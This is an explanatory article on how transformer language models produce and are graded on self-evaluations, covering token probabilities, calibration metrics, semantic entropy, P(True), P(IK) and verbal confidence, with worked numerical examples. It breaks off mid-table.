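# How transformer language models evaluate and score their own outputs

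## How a transformer writes text, and what it means for it to score that text

A transformer language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, each time computing a probability for every piece that could come next. Transformers underlie ChatGPT, Claude and most other current AI assistants. These models can also produce judgements of their answers, such as a number for how likely an answer is to be right, a verdict of true or false, or a paragraph listing the answer's faults. People use these judgements to decide which answers to trust, software uses them to decide whether an automated agent should act or stop, and developers use them in training. The word "self-evaluation" is used for all of these judgements, although they are computed in quite different ways. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the network produces an answer.

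### From prompt to answer

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces beginners to the inside of a model with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split differs from model to model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a fixed stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. One run through the stack, from input to next-token probabilities, is called a forward pass.

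Each layer updates the vector at each position by adding to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, writes the new vector as the sum of the old vector, the output of an attention module and the output of a multilayer perceptron. The perceptron works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions using three further vectors per token, called the query, key and value. The layer compares one position's query with the keys of other positions, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. At the final "of", for instance, a heavy weight on the last piece of "Colosseum" brings information about the building to the position where the model predicts the next word. In standard language models attention is causal, meaning that each position draws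 only on itself and earlier positions.

After its last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works through this step with a toy vocabulary of three tokens and raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. If we call the tokens "Rome", "Naples" and "Paris", their probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The software running the model then samples, meaning it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Before applying softmax, the software can divide the raw scores by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Rome" to 0.86, and a temperature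 of 2 lowers it to 0.50.

Suppose the software draws "Rome". It appends this token to the text and runs the network again for the next one, a procedure called autoregression. If the model now assigns a probability of 0.91 to the special token that ends a reply, and the software draws that token, the answer is complete. The answer's probability is 0.66 × 0.91, or about 0.60, and its log-probability is the logarithm of that, −0.51.

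The second run can reuse work from the first because no position draws on later ones. Adding "Rome" leaves the keys and values at earlier positions unchanged, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. It processes the whole prompt in parallel once. After that, each new token requires a pass for only one position, which reads the stored keys and values through attention. A recurrent network, the older design, instead carries a single running state forward. This caching depends on causal attention. In diffusion language models, every position draws on every other, so stored keys and values become outdated, as *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) explains.

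Standard generation discards the probabilities after each draw and passes on only the chosen token, a loss that Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*. So when someone later asks the model how sure it is about "Rome", the figure 0.66 is not in its input. The cache still holds the keys and values from the "of" position, which the layers computed on the way to that figure, but only experiments can settle whether a later judgement draws on them.

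The cache also carries no record of who wrote a token. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, rely on this when they paste an answer that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, generated earlier back into a prompt. Because a forward pass depends only on the tokens so far, the same text yields the same activations as when the model wrote it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic, acknowledge in a footnote that their models could not tell their own tokens from a third party's. A model can treat the two differently only if the surrounding text differs, for example in the markers that show whose turn it is in a chat.

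The weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, stay constant while the model writes or scores text. Training sets them beforehand, typically in three stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the actual next token across trillions of tokens of text. Tuning on human preferences fits a separate reward model to people's rankings of replies, then makes replies that the reward model scores highly more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a program that checks each answer, for example by running unit tests or comparing it with the known solution, and makes answers that pass more likely.

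### Four things called self-evaluation

Anyone with access to the output probabilities can read the 0.60 for "Rome" and treat it as a score. The network computes that number in the course of writing, and it is the probability of a wording rather than of a fact. If the probability is spread over "Rome", "Rome, Italy" and "the Italian capital", each gets a modest figure, however well the training data support the fact. Still, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these probabilities are the only confidence signal that exists by construction. Somebody has to elicit or interpret any other signal.

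One such elicited signal is a verdict the model gives on request. The user adds a question like "Is this answer correct?", and the model processes the prompt, answer and question, then generates a reply such as "True" or "80%". This reply is new text, also produced by next-token prediction, and has its own probabilities. The probability of "True" as the next token after the question is called P(True).

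A written critique names faults in a reply, for example that it gives the city but not the country. It does not need to include a score. Once the critique is in the context, the model can attend to it when generating later tokens, so a revised answer may differ from the original.

A score can also be a training signal, a number that an optimisation procedure uses to change the weights. It can come from the model's own probabilities or verdicts, a separate reward model, or a checking program. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites several successes with internal signals as rewards. When training ends, the model keeps the changed weights but not the score, and it may never compute anything resembling that score.

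None of these implies the others. Every language model produces output probabilities, but a freshly pretrained one might respond to a request for a verdict with more quiz questions. A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, or the reverse, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note from earlier experiments. Since a critique is just text, a model can write a fluent one about an answer with nothing wrong in it. A model that learned from unit tests will pass more unit tests, but predicting which of its programs will fail is a different skill.

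### Grading a self-score

Most of the evidence on self-evaluation consists of a numerical score for each answer. Grading these scores requires only knowing whether each answer was right. The table below lists ten invented answers, each with three invented scores.

| Answer | Right? | Two-level score | Flat score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
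| 3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 4 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 5 | no | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 6 | yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 7 | yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 8 | no | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 9 | no | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 10 | no | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| *Calibration error* | | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| *Brier score* | | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| *AUROC* | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Accuracy is 6 out of 10. That is a fact about the answers and is the same in every column.

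Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers are right, so nine in ten answers with confidence 0.9 should be correct. Calibration is usually summarized by expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With the two-level score, four of the five answers at 0.9 are right and two of the five at 0.5, so both gaps are 0.1 and the error is 0.10. The flat score has a single bin with confidence and accuracy both at 0.6, so its error is zero. The inflated score is off by 0.05 on its six right answers and by 0.85 on its four wrong ones, which averages to 0.37. If those ten answers are put into one bin, the error falls to 0.31 although no score has changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about this sensitivity to the choice of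 bins.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Under the two-level score, a right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total before averaging, the wrong one at 0.9 adds 0.81, and every answer at 0.5 adds 0.25, for an average of 0.21. The Brier score can also be split into three terms, which *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason with calibrated confidence, lists as calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every column, and it is the only nonzero term for the flat score. For the two-level score, miscalibration adds 0.01 and resolution subtracts 0.04, because the score separates the answers into a group that is right more often and one that is right less often.

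AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The two-level score ranks the right answer higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and ranks it lower in 2, so its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The flat score ties in every pair, which gives 0.5, the same as chance. The inflated score ranks the right answer higher in all 24 pairs, which gives 1.

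So the column with perfect calibration can't tell right answers from wrong ones, while the column with the worst calibration separates them perfectly. The flat score has the more serious defect, because no relabelling can fix it. Relabelling 0.95 as 1 and 0.85 as 0 makes the inflated score flawless, and its AUROC doesn't change because the order stays the same. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), a benchmark on high-stakes subjects, found a milder version of this split in practice. The best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at picking out correct answers.

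Real scores tend to resemble the two-level column. When Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B state its confidence, they measured a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found most AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.85, though those studies tested older models such as GPT-4. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its low-confidence answers until only 5% are wrong means losing 52% of the correct ones. The loss is about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Developers rarely publish such figures for newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

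### Looking inside the network

Grades of this kind treat the model as a closed box. To find out where a judgement comes from, researchers work on the activations.

A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether the answer so far is correct. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the activations contain information about that property, but the model's later layers may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes probes that did considerably better than chance even on a property distributed as random noise. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews experiments in which researchers removed a property that probes had easily detected, which did not necessarily do much harm to the network's performance on its original task.

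Researchers use steering to test whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. They add a vector to the activations during a run and watch the output. The vector may be the probe's own direction, or the average activation over one set of examples minus the average over a contrasting set. A consistent shift in the output is evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but Barez and colleagues caution that the added vector may work through pathways the model does not normally use.

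Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. When Lincroft and colleagues insert the layer-20 activation at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum prompt, the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". The direction of the patch determines what it tests, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains. Patching from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching from a corrupted run into an intact one tests whether the behaviour needs it. The second test can miss a component if a backup elsewhere in the network compensates for its loss.

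In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) show how far these methods can diverge on a single model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on an arithmetic puzzle in which it marks each attempt as working or not. In most layers, a probe on the activations detected with over 90% accuracy whether the model had found a solution, and adding the probe's direction to the activations could flip the model's verdict. Yet switching off the internal components that best matched the "solution found" direction did not change the verdict. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the units that make up an attention module, stopped the checking.

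## Scores taken from output probabilities and from repeated answers

The model produced the 0.60 for "Rome" while writing its answer. Scores like this can be obtained without asking the model a further question, either by reading the probabilities it produced while writing or by running the same prompt several times and measuring how far the answers agree.

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times at temperature 1 and gets the answers below. The numbers are invented. Each word counts as one token, except "It's", which counts as two, and every answer also includes the token that ends a reply.

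| Answer | Times sampled | Probability | Log-probability | Tokens | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 2 | −0.46 |
| It's Canberra | 2 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 4 | −0.40 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 2 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 7 | −0.23 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 2 | −1.15 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 7 | −0.33 |

### Scores from a single answer

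The log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the prompt and the tokens before it. A sum closer to zero means a more probable answer. "Canberra" gets −0.92 and the full sentence about Canberra gets −1.61 because the sentence was half as probable, though both are equally true. As with "Rome" and "the Italian capital", several wordings share the probability of one fact.

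Each extra token multiplies in another number below one, so the sum also tends to penalise long answers. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides by the number of tokens:

log-probability per token = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Perplexity, a standard measure of language models, is *e* raised to the power of minus this average, so it ranks answers in the same order. Length normalisation often helps in practice, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that it has "little theoretical justification in the literature". In the table, it ranks the wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" (−0.33) above the bare word "Canberra" (−0.46). After "The", the next four words are almost certain, so including them in the average offsets the low probability of "Sydney".

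Wording matters much less when the answers form a short fixed list, as in a multiple-choice question. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all valid labels, so that probability given to other text doesn't affect the score. This raised AUROC by up to 33%.

Another family of scores looks at the whole distribution at each position instead of only the token that the software drew. Entropy measures how widely the model has spread its probability:

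H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The first token of the Australian answers can be "Canberra" (0.4), "The" (0.3), "It" (0.2) or "Sydney" (0.1), which gives an entropy of 1.28. Much of that is uncertainty about how to start the sentence. After "The capital of Australia is", only the choice of city remains, with odds of two to one for Canberra, and the entropy is 0.64. Averaging entropy over tokens mixes uncertainty about the wording with uncertainty about the city.

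Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, instead measure how far the distribution lies from a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely:

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ log(V × p(v)), averaged over all positions in the answer

V is the vocabulary size. For a uniform distribution, every logarithm is zero, and so is the score. The toy vocabulary from earlier, with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, scores 0.28, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 score 1.98. Every token in the vocabulary has the same weight in this sum, so the score depends mostly on how small the probabilities of the rejected tokens are.

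Kang and colleagues sampled up to 64 responses per maths problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared different scores for selecting the best one. Only selection by self-certainty kept improving up to 64 samples. With the other scores, it levelled off or got worse after 16. Those scores were also biased towards long responses. Some responses that scored well on perplexity never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself. Repetitive text is predictable, so its tokens have high probabilities.

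Single-answer scores are generally weak. *Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several on five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On maths problems, the average AUROC was 0.64 for perplexity and 0.65 for entropy. On reasoning questions, both fell to about 0.57, not far above guessing.

### Agreement between several answers

Repeated sampling takes more computation but gives better information. In self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, the model works through a problem several times and the software keeps the most common final answer. In the Australian example, Canberra wins by eight votes to two. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. This took 511 extra attempts per question and 100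 million extra tokens.

Voting also beats choosing the answer with the best self-certainty, averaging 56.15% against 52.71% across four benchmarks in tests by Kang and colleagues. They combined the two methods by ranking the N responses by self-certainty and giving the response at rank r a vote of (N − r + 1)ᵖ, where p sets how much the ranking counts. The best p gave an average of 56.51%, a gain so small that the choice of p could account for much of it. Voting needs answers that software can match, and any two programs that a model writes are unlikely to be identical. Self-certainty can still be used to choose among programs, and on a programming benchmark it improved on taking the most likely token at each step.

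SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, extends the idea to longer texts. It compares each statement in one response with other responses to the same prompt. If one response to a request for a biography gives the birthplace as Leeds and the others give five different towns, that birthplace is probably made up.

Semantic entropy is a way to measure disagreement when answers are free text. The method has three steps:

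1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. A second language model judges this. The procedure compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over groups: SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the share of probability that belongs to meaning c.

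Plain entropy over the five wordings in the table is 1.47. Grouping them by answer gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.50 because it no longer includes uncertainty about phrasing. If the probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace them, which gives the same result here.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024 on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions came from five sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and simple arithmetic. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and graded a separate answer sampled at low temperature. Averaged over the 30 pairings of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for plain entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe on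 the model's final activations. Semantic entropy outperformed the probe even though it needs no labelled examples and the probe was trained on them. Still, 0.79 is well below 0.95, the level at which withholding doubtful answers no longer means losing many correct ones in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

The team also split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied. Semantic entropy again had a higher AUROC than P(True) or directly asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

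The grouping step is fragile. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The judge put these in separate groups, so the method flagged a correct answer. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that such groupings matched a human rater's on 80 to 89% of answer pairs. Another objection, from *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), is that slight changes to the model can shift the underlying probabilities a lot.

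Later research has also reduced the computation needed. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single forward pass, so repeated sampling is unnecessary once the probe is trained. *SEReDeEP* (2025) adapts the approach to systems that look up documents before answering. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) handles individual claims more simply, by labelling each of 25 responses as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards the claim and computing the entropy over those labels.

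### When the model is reliably wrong

Suppose a second model answers "Sydney" nine times out of ten and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" once, and its output probabilities match these frequencies.

| Score | First model, mostly Canberra | Second model, always Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the commonest answer | −0.92 | −0.11 |
| The same, per token | −0.46 | −0.05 |
| Entropy at the first token | 1.28 | 0.33 |
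| Plain entropy over wordings | 1.47 | 0.33 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0 |
| Share of the vote | 80% | 100% |

The second model gets better scores on every line, even though it is always wrong. *Reliability Scales Inversely* points out that semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT both depend only on the model's own output distribution. Any score based only on the shape of that distribution, whatever its formula, will be the same for a model that always answers "Canberra" and one that always answers "Sydney" with the same probabilities.

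Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with the random seed. They say it does not help with mistakes a model has learned from its training data. Their AUROC counted both kinds of error, so its high value suggests that a good share of the models' errors varied from sample to sample. Those models date from 2023, and the share may well be different in newer ones.

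### What preference tuning does to the probabilities

Training strongly affects how well output probabilities are calibrated. The best-known early evidence is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared the probability GPT-4 gave each answer letter on multiple-choice exam questions with how often that letter was right. The two matched closely after pretraining, but much less closely after post-training, which included preference tuning.

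An answer letter is a single token, so that test avoided the problem of wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended it to free-text answers in more than 650 experiments at Apple. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In the first Australian example, that share would be 0.8. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but many tuned models were overconfident. Among the pretrained models, those with under a billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

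One comparison isolates the cause fairly well because it follows a single model through training. Mistral-7B was well calibrated after pretraining and stayed fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. It was badly miscalibrated after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies.

This may be because the two kinds of training favour different probabilities. Suppose that 80% of the relevant training text names Canberra as the capital and 20% names Sydney. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p for the actual next token, which is lowest when the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.8. If later training gives a reward of 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney, the expected reward equals the probability of Canberra, so it is highest when that probability is 1. A penalty for drifting from the starting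 model slows the move towards certainty, but the reward still favours it. Xie and colleagues give the same explanation in general form. Near-certainty is harmless where the favoured answer is right, but it makes a model overconfident if it spreads to questions where the favoured answer is wrong.

It is less obvious why pretraining, which scores only single tokens, should calibrate whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model could easily be improved. If a model gave its most likely answer 70% of the probability but that answer was right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability in all such cases would reduce its training loss. To make this adjustment, the network has to be able to predict, before writing the first token, how its own answers will be distributed. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left. They conjecture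 that pretraining finds these improvements, and they have some evidence for it. They trained small add-ons to predict the answer distributions of Qwen2.5 models, and the models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

The argument also implies that calibration should suffer when a model reasons step by step, because the model then usually can't predict its final answer at the start. This happened on maths problems, where untuned models that reasoned first became underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but appeared in only a modest share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect calibration to fail on common misconceptions, which would include the case of the model that always answers "Sydney". Most people use tuned models, often ones that reason at length, so the good calibration of pretrained models is of limited use to them.

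Calibration varies a good deal among newer tuned models. Xie and colleagues tested five open models on four tasks with fixed labels. Average calibration error ranged from 0.04 for GLM-4 9B to 0.25 for Gemma 3 4B, but average AUROC varied much less, from 0.74 to 0.82. The poorly calibrated models' probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 but still separated right from wrong answers.

The damage is at least partly reversible. The same team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, already trained with reinforcement learning, to imitate correct answers, including some it had generated itself. Across seven tasks, three of which got the score by asking the model a yes-or-no question, the calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and the AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879.

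### Weighted votes in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long stretch of working before the final answer. In a plain vote a careless attempt counts as much as a careful one. DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, uses token probabilities to tell them apart. Its confidence at each position is

C = −(1/k) Σ log p(v), summed over the k most likely tokens

C is higher when the model is more confident, despite the minus sign. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others in the top k have tiny probabilities and large negative logarithms, so C is high. C is close to self-certainty, but it sums over only the top k tokens.

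An average over a whole attempt can hide a short passage where the reasoning broke down. DeepConf therefore averages C over windows of up to 2,048 tokens and scores each attempt by the windows with the lowest averages or by its last 2,048 tokens. It then weights each attempt's vote by this score and can also discard all but the highest-scoring attempts.

Weighting votes by average confidence had almost no effect by itself. With 512 attempts per question on the 2025 AIME, it raised the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% to 97.1%. Keeping only the 10% of attempts with the most confident endings raised that to 99.9%, and raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 82.3% to 87.4%. On another contest, HMMT, the same filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%, because the model's most confident attempts were wrong on some problems. Each contest has only 30 problems,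 so one problem is worth 3.3 points, about the size of both GPT-OSS-120B's gain to 99.9% and its loss on HMMT. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) repeated the comparison with 128 attempts per question, and scores of this type hardly changed the outcome of the vote except when the filter discarded 90% of the attempts.

DeepConf's token savings are easier to establish. It can also abandon an attempt midway when the model's confidence falls below a threshold set from 16 complete attempts at the same question. Across three models and four contests, the stricter version used between 44% and 85% fewer tokens than a full vote, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +7.8 points. Part of the saving comes from stopping once one answer holds 95% of the vote weight, which plain voting could also do. Developers have also used majority votes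 and self-certainty as training rewards.

### Diffusion language models

All of the log-probability formulas require a model to write from left to right, so that each token has a probability given the ones before it. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, so it has no such sequence of probabilities to multiply.

The standard substitute is to blank out a random selection of tokens in the finished answer, take the probabilities that the model gives to the original tokens, and average over many such selections. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*, propose a score called DiSE that needs less computation. They feed the complete answer back in with nothing blanked out and average the log-probability that the model gives to each token at its own position.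 This score would be uninformative if the model had learned to copy visible tokens, but it is trained only to predict blanked-out ones. They argue that its predictions therefore still reflect how well each token fits its surroundings.

On maths and arithmetic problems, DiSE gave LLaDA-Instruct-8B an average AUROC of 0.637 with one forward pass, compared with 0.573 for the standard substitute with 32 passes. The gap was smaller with a newer version of the model, LLaDA-1.5-8B, where DiSE scored 0.592 and the substitute scored 0.567.

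## Asking the model for a verdict or a confidence figure

A model that always answers "Sydney" scores perfectly on every measure based on agreement between its answers. Asking it whether "Sydney" is right might still expose the error, because the model then runs a new computation with the answer in the input. The user can ask for a verdict and read the probability the model assigns to it, or ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers.

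### P(True) step by step

Kadavath and colleagues set out the P(True) procedure in 2022:

1. Give the model a question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", and sample an answer. Suppose it is "Sydney".
2. Write a new prompt that contains the question, the proposed answer "Sydney", and a choice between (A) True and (B) False.
3. End the prompt with "The proposed answer is:" and run the network once.
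4. Read the probabilities that the model gives to the two labels as the next piece of text.

Computing P(True) doesn't require sampling a verdict. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.27 to "True", 0.63 to "False" and 0.10 to everything else. P(True) is then 0.27, or 0.30 after dividing by 0.90, the two labels' combined probability.

P(True) is also an output probability, but it avoids the problem of wording because "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" can both have a P(True) close to 1.

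### What the 2022 experiments found

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly always without preference tuning. They first measured calibration on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and worsened calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing concrete options was evidently easier for the models than deciding whether any of them was true.

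The models then judged their own answers on five tasks: trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, short Python programs, and guessing the missing last word of a passage. This was harder than judging answers written by people. A model usually samples answers to which it assigns a relatively high probability, so it tends to have trouble recognising the wrong ones. Smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to classify as right or wrong, and larger models were better judges.

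P(True) depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. With six fixed, hand-written examples, the 52-billion-parameter model separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, and almost every arithmetic answer got a P(True) above 0.5. Using 20 examples from the task itself mainly improved calibration and did less for AUROC, so it rescaled the score more than it reordered the answers. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size.

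Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped further on the short-answer tasks, but helped less on programs and maths problems. The samples provide concrete alternatives, as a multiple-choice question does. They also show which answer is most common, so part of the gain may come from an implicit majority vote. Semantic entropy, which measures agreement among samples directly, outperformed P(True) in tests by Farquhar and colleagues.

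### When judging is easier than producing

Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models were improving faster at verification than at generation. This is plausible because many problems have answers that are easier to check than to find. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes a search, while checking that 89 × 97 gives 8,633 takes one multiplication. Causal attention is another reason to expect this from a transformer. The model must commit to the early tokens of an answer before it generates the later ones, but it can attend to the whole answer when it gives a verdict.

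When the answer is a recalled fact, the model has much less to check. It can't calculate that "Sydney" is false and has only the associations in its weights, which produced "Sydney" in the first place. Seeing the name may still bring up something that the question alone did not.

The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. It is easy to mismeasure, because a model that gets 10% of its answers right can judge them with 90% accuracy by calling every one wrong. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into a version of this problem in *LUMOS* when they tested OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data, on multiple-choice questions about material in that data and about later news. The table gives the results for academic texts and for one of the two news sets.

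| Model and material | Own answers right | Own answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, academic texts in training data | 83% | 84% |
| 32B, later news | 44% | 55% |
| 7B, academic texts in training data | 76% | 28% |
| 7B, later news | 34% | 61% |

Ye and colleagues interpret the results as showing that self-judgement is reliable on trained content and collapses on unseen content. But the 32-billion-parameter model could have scored 83% on the academic texts by approving all its answers, and 56% on the news by rejecting them all. Rejecting nearly every answer would also roughly produce the smaller model's reversal. The news questions were unusually hard too, because the team had removed any that one of the models could answer without seeing the options. Unlike these percentages, an AUROC would show whether the verdicts carry information about individual answers.

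### P(IK): predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict the probability that they could answer a question, before proposing an answer. They called this P(IK), for "I know". For each question, they sampled 30 answers and graded them. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added a small output unit that produces a probability at the last token of the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model.

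The largest model learned this well for trivia, but the skill carried over only partly to other tasks. The second column below shows the AUROC after training on trivia alone, and the third after training on the first four tasks in the table.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing last word | 0.61 | 0.85 |
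| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration transferred less well than ranking. After trivia training, for instance, P(IK) was far too low on nearly all the missing-word questions.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although its training had included only bare questions. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Good hints raised P(IK) on maths problems, and misleading hints also raised it, but by less.

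A model might give a high P(IK) only because it has learned which questions are easy, and not because it knows anything about itself. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions that only it got right and 0.41 on those that only the other got right. The second model's averages were 0.48 and 0.41, respectively. P(IK) therefore contains some information specific to each model, but not much.

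### Confidence in words and numbers

Reading P(True) or P(IK) requires access to probabilities or to the network, which many commercial services don't provide. Verbal confidence requires only a prompt, such as a request for an answer and the probability that it is correct. The model writes the figure as ordinary text, so sampling can produce "80%" on one run and "90%" on the next. Kumaran and colleagues trace the figure to activations that form while the model writes its answer.

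Preference tuning distorts a model's output probabilities, so preference-tuned models were an obvious place to try asking for confidence directly. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) tested five of them on trivia, science exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. Most of the models did not reveal token probabilities, so the team sampled ten answers per question and used the share of the most common answer instead. They compared this share with several kinds of stated confidence. The calibration errors on science questions were as follows:

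| Model | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
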